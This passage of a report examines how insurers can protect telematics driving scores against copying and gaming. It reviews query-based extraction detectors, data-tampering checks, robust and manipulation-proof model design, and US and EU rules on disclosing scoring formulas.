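| PRADA | 100 | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | 500 | 0.05% | 94–97% | 2–4% |
| VarDetect | 100 | 0.15% | 100% | 1–17% |
| VarDetect | 500 | 0.13% | 100% | 74–100% |
| HODA, 11 snapshots | 50 | 0.02% | 100% | 99.7–99.9% |
| HODA, 11 snapshots | 100 | 0.02% | 100% | 100% |

PRADA almost never detected the natural photographs, and on a second classifier with 100 kinds of object it detected none, even after 1,000 queries. The natural photographs also produced the best copies, with about 80% fidelity on the first classifier, compared with just over 40% for the altered images.

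Even at HODA's low false-alarm rate, an insurer would falsely accuse 200 people each time it checked a million honest customers. The real number could be higher, because the simulated honest users drew their images from the same collection that was used to set the alarm threshold, and real customers differ from one another much more than those simulated users did.

An attacker can hide by mixing in normal queries, but if 90% of the queries are normal, the attack takes ten times as many in total. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave the attacker 1,000 normal images to mix in, repeated where necessary. HODA still detected most attacks given enough queries, up to the 4,000 they could test. The exceptions were attacks that used natural photographs against the first classifier when 90% of the queries were normal.

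An attacker can also avoid detection by using many accounts. HODA assumes that each user has one account, tied to an email address or phone number, and that different users' queries can be told apart. It needs 50 queries from a user, so an attacker who sends ten from each of a hundred accounts never reaches that number on any account. *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* also describes query detection as vulnerable to coordinated or stealthy attacks. A monitor that pools evidence across accounts, like the one in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, would first have to work out which accounts belong together.

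Detection hardly works for a score earned by driving. The detectors look for inputs that honest customers wouldn't send, but the driver's inputs are a customer's ordinary days. At one score a day, HODA would also need more than three months to collect its 100 queries, and PRADA would need 16 months to collect 500. A detector is more useful on a website that gives quotes for invented customers, though an attacker there can invent realistic ones. In Fischer's simulation, realistic profiles were also more useful for training the copy than artificial sweeps, so avoiding detection might not make the copy any worse.

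None of these detection rates comes from insurance data, and comparing results across papers is risky. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that research on model stealing has no well-established way to evaluate attacks, and that researchers differ in what they assume attackers know and how they measure success.

### What honest drivers lose

Every customer gets the blurred score, including the great majority who will never try to copy the predictor. Zhao and colleagues say that balancing a model's protection against its usefulness is particularly difficult when the stakes are high. Blurring a driving score mainly reduces what drivers can learn from it.

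Prompt feedback matters because drivers may not otherwise know what they did. Tesla says its cars give no sound or visual alert when a driver brakes too hard or turns too sharply. The driver finds out afterwards from the app's timeline of events for each trip. Someone who sees a low score ten minutes after an abrupt stop can probably connect the two, but this is harder with a monthly score that covers hundreds of stops.

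Rounding scores to whole numbers can hide gradual progress that the insurer would like to encourage. Leaving more room behind the car ahead is one of the safest ways to improve, but a driver with a score near 90 who cuts unsafe following from 20% to 12% gains only 0.4 points, which a whole-number score may not show.

How much drivers learn from precise, prompt feedback is less certain. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* followed 498 new customers of an insurer in western Europe for up to 35 weeks. Their phone app showed a score from 0 to 100 after every trip and marked risky events on a map, but drivers earned no money for a good score. In about 35% of later weeks, drivers scored at least five points higher than in their first week. But of the 212 drivers with enough data to show a trend, only 30 showed clear, lasting improvement, even by a lenient statistical test.

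Drivers who started with low scores improved most often, and their scores tended to be higher after they had spent more time in the app. The link was weak overall, and most people stopped looking at the app after the first few weeks. Some of the low scorers' improvement may also be chance, since a driver whose first week was unusually bad will tend to do better afterwards anyway. The study had no comparison group that received vaguer or delayed scores, so it can't show whether drivers would improve less if their scores were blurred.

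Earlier studies reviewed in the same paper had mixed results. Wouters and Bos found 20% fewer accidents among company vehicles whose drivers knew a recorder was monitoring them and got feedback, although the reduction was statistically significant in only some fleets. Farmer, Kirley and McCartt gave parents feedback on 85 teenage drivers through a website, but the parents rarely looked at it and the teenagers' driving didn't change.

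The largest of these studies, by Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, used data on more than 100,000 customers of an American insurer. The average score of those with monitored policies rose from 62.05 in the first week to 67.87 in the 26th, helped by financial rewards as well as feedback. That is less than a quarter of a point a week. At that rate, a whole-number score would change about once a month for a typical driver, and a score reported in ten-point bands could hide six months of improvement for many drivers.

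An insurer could reduce this loss by showing drivers each hard stop on a map straight after the trip, but releasing the score only once a month, in bands. Drivers could act on the map, which would reveal almost nothing about the formula because it would not show how many points they lost for each stop.

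## Defences that still work when the formula is known

Query limits and blurred scores slow down a driver who is trying to discover the formula, but they don't hinder one who already has it from a good copy, a leak or, in Tesla's case, the company's own website. Cipher designers plan for this situation by following Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883 and holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

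An insurer can keep a driving score's weights secret, but they have to fit the crash data. If they leak, the insurer can't replace them at random, as it could a cryptographic key.

The principle is also stricter than a score needs. One decrypted message can be a disaster, but a score that predicts crashes slightly less well because a few drivers game it is still useful. The principle is most useful to an insurer as a test, in which it assumes every driver has the formula and works out what they could gain without driving more safely.

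### Checking the data

The most direct way to gain is to send false data. In the 2010s, many insurers gave customers a device that plugged into the car and recorded its speed every second. Guan, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *From Physical to Cyber*, showed that a customer could falsify the data reaching the devices of seven American insurers, and found no sign that the insurers were checking the data. The insurers' websites listed a simulated trip in which the car travelled at 157 mph for about 80 minutes.

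The experiment didn't show that anyone would have received a discount, because the researchers stopped after three weeks and the insurers calculated the first discount after 30 days. But if many customers did this successfully, the damage would go beyond cheap policies. Luciano, Cattaneo and Kenett (2023) point out in *Adversarial AI in Insurance* that an insurer that underestimates its customers' risk also sets aside too little money for claims.

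Guan and colleagues proposed adding an accelerometer to the device and sealing it against tampering. If the car's speed data shows gentle braking while the accelerometer registers a violent stop, one of them must be wrong. A statistical model takes each second's acceleration and predicts a range for the change in speed, and a reported change outside that range sets off an alarm. The insurer needs the model because calculating speed directly from the accelerometer would let small errors add up over time.

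Rough roads and engine vibration make the relationship noisy, so the model combines ten regressions instead of fitting one line. It is trained only on genuine driving, so the insurer doesn't have to guess how someone might falsify the data.

Volunteers tested the system on 89 trips, covering 1,034 miles in cars from six manufacturers. Forty of the trips contained falsified speeds, although fewer than 1% of all readings were false. The system missed 1.3% of the false readings and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the genuine ones.

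Even at these rates, most alarms would be false, because genuine readings far outnumber false ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 readings are false. The system flags about 99 of the 100 false readings, but also 317 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 24% of its alarms are right. If 0.1% of the readings are false, that share drops to 3%. With one reading a second, an honest driver would set off about 115 false alarms an hour.

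An insurer would therefore need to look for runs of alarms. Guan and colleagues found that false alarms were scattered over time, while falsified readings clustered during a hard stop. If false alarms were independent, an honest driver would set off three in a row about once every 8.5 hours of driving, and four in a row about once every 265 hours. But a hard stop may last only two or three seconds, so waiting for a longer run would miss more falsified stops. False alarms may also cluster on a rough road. The researchers report that their system caught every falsified hard stop. They also claim that it wouldn't accuse honest drivers, but they support this with a typical example, not a count.

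They also concede that an attacker who knew the predicted range could keep false readings inside it. They consider this infeasible because telematics devices have little computing power, which is a weak reason now that computing power is so cheap. A better argument for the check is that it limits how false a reading can be without setting off an alarm, even if the attacker knows how the check works. The amount of protection then depends on how narrow the range is.

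The check also depends on a trustworthy accelerometer, and confidence in sealed devices has fallen since 2016. Aghamirkarimi, Aghamirkarimi and colleagues (2026), in *SP2UBI*, say that the devices at best resist tampering or reveal it afterwards, and that an attacker can mislead some sensors without opening the case. They propose that roadside radio equipment independently measure a passing car's speed. The system compares speeds and calculates risk on encrypted data, so the insurer never sees the driver's trips. One round of the calculation took 41.2 milliseconds in their tests.

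Earlier systems relied on spot checks or audits that could reveal where a driver had been, so this would improve privacy. But it is only a proposal, and it checks only speed.

Many insurers have also moved from plug-in devices to phones. Qi, Woolway and colleagues (2025), in *Telematics in Insurance*, describe phones as cheaper and more versatile, but it is hard to keep a phone in a stable position, which makes its measurements harder to interpret. They reviewed 30 papers published between 2021 and 2024, and only a few explicitly mentioned problems with data quality. It isn't clear how many insurers now run checks like the one Guan and colleagues proposed.

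### Training a model to resist small changes

A model that reacts too strongly to small differences can give wrong estimates even from genuine data. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Robustness of Traffic Crash Risk Evaluation via Adversarial Mix-Up*, tested this on a neural network that estimates crash risk from traffic conditions. They created altered inputs by mixing records from before crashes with records of ordinary traffic, and kept these inputs realistic by using the known relationship between traffic speed, density and flow.

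The altered inputs cut the model's accuracy by 8% and its sensitivity (the share of crash cases it detects) by 18%. The researchers then used adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered inputs labelled with the right answers. This prevented 76.5% of the loss in accuracy and 98.9% of the loss in sensitivity, which would leave losses of about 1.9% and 0.2%.

The altered inputs represented natural fluctuations in traffic, not changes an attacker chose using a copy of the model. Someone with a copy of the retrained model could search it for remaining weaknesses, and the experiment doesn't show how many they would find.

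Models that predict crashes from video can have the same weakness. *SECURE* (2026) reports that small disturbances significantly changed the output of one such model, CRASH, and proposes further training to stabilise it.

Robust training can make a model worse at recognising rare events, a serious drawback when those events are crashes. Bai, Ji and colleagues studied models that predict crime and traffic accidents across a city, where most places have none at any given time. Standard adversarial training widened the gap between the models' performance on common and rare cases. Yu and colleagues designed their training to account for this imbalance.

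A more basic problem for driver scores is that robust training assumes a small change in the input shouldn't change the score much. That makes sense for random variation in traffic, but a driver who brakes hard less often may have become safer. Suppose Tesla required that a change of half a percentage point in hard braking never change the score by more than one point. A driver who cut hard braking from 2% to 1% on otherwise clean days could gain at most two points, compared with 6.1 under the current formula. The limit would be the same whether the driver did this by leaving more room or by no longer braking for cyclists.

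### Choosing features that are hard to game

It is better to measure things that drivers can't easily improve without becoming safer. For example, an insurer could count a hard stop only if the car was less than two seconds behind another vehicle when the stop began. Braking hard for a cyclist on an otherwise empty road then wouldn't affect the score, and the obvious way to avoid the penalty would be to leave more room. The drawback is that the score would ignore a distracted driver who keeps braking late for red lights, even though that habit may predict crashes very well.

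Another option is to count the total seconds of hard braking in a month instead of the percentage. Extra gentle braking would then no longer offset hard braking. But people who drive more would tend to get worse scores, even though Tesla's premiums already account for mileage separately.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, show how to build the cost of changing a feature into the formula itself. They assume that this cost rises with the square of the change. In the simplest case, a feature has a weight β, and changing it by Δ costs the person cΔ²/2. The person's net gain is

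βΔ − cΔ²/2

This is largest when Δ = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c. Halving the weight therefore cuts the increase to a quarter.

If c were the same for everyone, all the scores would rise equally and the insurer could subtract the increase. But c varies from person to person. With β = 2, someone with c = 1 gains four points and someone with c = 4 gains one, even if neither drives more safely. Björkegren and colleagues choose the weights that will predict best after people have responded to them, even though those weights fit the original data less well.

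Researchers tested the method on 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded how they used their phones. They first measured how hard different habits were to change by paying randomly chosen participants to change particular ones, such as making more calls in a week. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, and averages were easier to change than measures of variation. The researchers then offered rewards of up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to people whose phone use led the app to classify them in a certain way, for example as having a high income.

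Telling participants how the rule worked reduced the performance of ordinary models by 23% on average, and that of the new method by about 8%. These figures come from the 2020 version of the paper, since revised as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

An insurer couldn't apply the method directly, because it doesn't cover features that themselves affect the outcome. Leaving more room while driving makes a crash less likely, whereas making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income. If leaving more room were easy, the method would give it less weight, even though the insurer should want to encourage it. The insurer would need to know how hard it is to change each feature without driving more safely, and an experiment to measure that could encourage dangerous driving.

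### Limiting one feature's influence

An insurer that doesn't know these costs can still limit how much any single feature affects the score. In Tesla's formula, the driver who scored 80.7 could gain 14.1 points by eliminating hard braking and changing nothing else. If Tesla halved the weight for hard braking, the same change would add 6.2 points.

But the driver's starting score would rise from 80.7 to 88.6 without any change in their driving. The predicted collision frequency would fall by 21%. If the original weight was right, the insurer would then be undercharging this driver. The insurer could recover some of the lost accuracy by refitting the other weights, but only if those features contain similar information.

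Capping a feature, as version 2.2 of the Safety Score does, stops one terrible day from ruining a driver's average, but it doesn't reduce what the driver can gain by changing a percentage that is already below the cap.

### Refitting the model

The insurer can also wait to see how people respond, then refit the model to the new data. This makes old copies less accurate, but if the formula is published, drivers can read the new one. The main benefit is that features that no longer predict crashes lose their weight.

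Refitting the model each time drivers adapt may never produce stable weights. If drivers learn that hard braking is penalised and avoid the penalty in ways that don't make them safer, hard braking predicts crashes less well, so the insurer lowers its weight. Drivers then stop avoiding it, the old relationship returns, and the next refit raises the weight again. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that repeated refitting could perform poorly and converge slowly or not at all.

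Refitting is also slow for car insurance because crashes are rare. In the United States, an insurer may also need to deal with a regulator. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that one state's guidance requires insurers and scoring-system vendors to promise not to change a system without filing the change first. Arizona's *Predictive Modeling Checklist* also covers changes to existing models, with a separate checklist for telematics.

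### What American insurers have to disclose

Insurers in the United States often have to show state regulators the models behind their prices, but customers can't necessarily see them. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) advises regulators that much of the information about a model is probably confidential or a trade secret, and that insurers should share major changes to the model with them. The association also reviews models for the states, and its *Model Review Manual* (NAIC, 2025) says the resulting reports are confidential and for regulators' use only.

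Claims Journal (2010) reported on a Nebraska bulletin about telematics devices. The public part of an insurer's filing must show that the devices affect the price and who is eligible. The insurer can put the calculation in a confidential part, but must identify what it wants to protect and explain why.

Some states protect other kinds of insurance score more broadly. Washington's rule, *Confidentiality of insurance scoring models* (2013), keeps scoring models confidential unless the insurance commissioner is taking enforcement action. Georgia's statute, *Filing scoring models with Commissioner of Insurance* (2018), treats filings about credit information as trade secrets. Neither was written for telematics, so an insurer couldn't assume that either covers a driving score.

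Regulators don't always accept a claim of secrecy. In a California rate case that wasn't about telematics, the state's insurance department opposed State Farm General's request to protect trade secrets (*CDI Opposition to SFG Motion for Protective Order*, 2025).

Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an insurer that refuses cover or charges more because of a consumer report must tell the customer and name the agency that supplied the report. If the insurer used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, but it doesn't have to disclose the formula. These rules may apply to a driving report from a data company, but they generally don't apply to data that an insurer collects through its own app.

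### What European law requires

European data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit assessment. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, among other things.

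The Court of Justice of the European Union decided that a woman was entitled to a clear explanation of how a company had actually used her data to reach its result. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Austrian court could accept an explanation of how different data would have changed the result.

The company also couldn't refuse just by claiming a trade secret. It had to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much she could see. The judgment ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

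This right applies to decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. An automatic refusal of car insurance would probably qualify, but a small change in a discount might not. An outside company that supplies driver scores could also have to explain them. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, an earlier judgment treated a score as an automated decision in its own right if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract.

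The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for some high-risk uses of AI. Its list includes pricing for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance.

### Publishing or withholding the formula

An insurer has commercial reasons to keep its formula secret. Rivals could otherwise use its expensive research for free, and European law protects a trade secret only while it remains secret, so publication is hard to undo. Secrecy also delays gaming when an insurer's features are easy to manipulate. The 23% loss in the Kenyan experiment suggests that publishing an ordinary model unchanged could cause large losses, although phone habits are probably easier to change than driving habits.

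But secrecy hinders ordinary customers more than people who would copy the formula. Customers have to guess what to improve, and the simulation with loan applications showed that their wrong guesses can also increase the institution's errors. Publishing the formula also lets outsiders look for bad incentives. Anyone with Tesla's formula can see that braking hard for a cyclist lowers the score, and can ask Tesla to fix this before it discourages a driver from braking.

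The case for publishing the formula is therefore strongest once the insurer has checked its data and removed the features that are easiest to game. Until then, it could tell each driver how a change in their own record would have affected their score, in line with the European judgment. These counterfactual explanations are more useful to most people than a formula with seven exponents, but they make the formula easier to copy.
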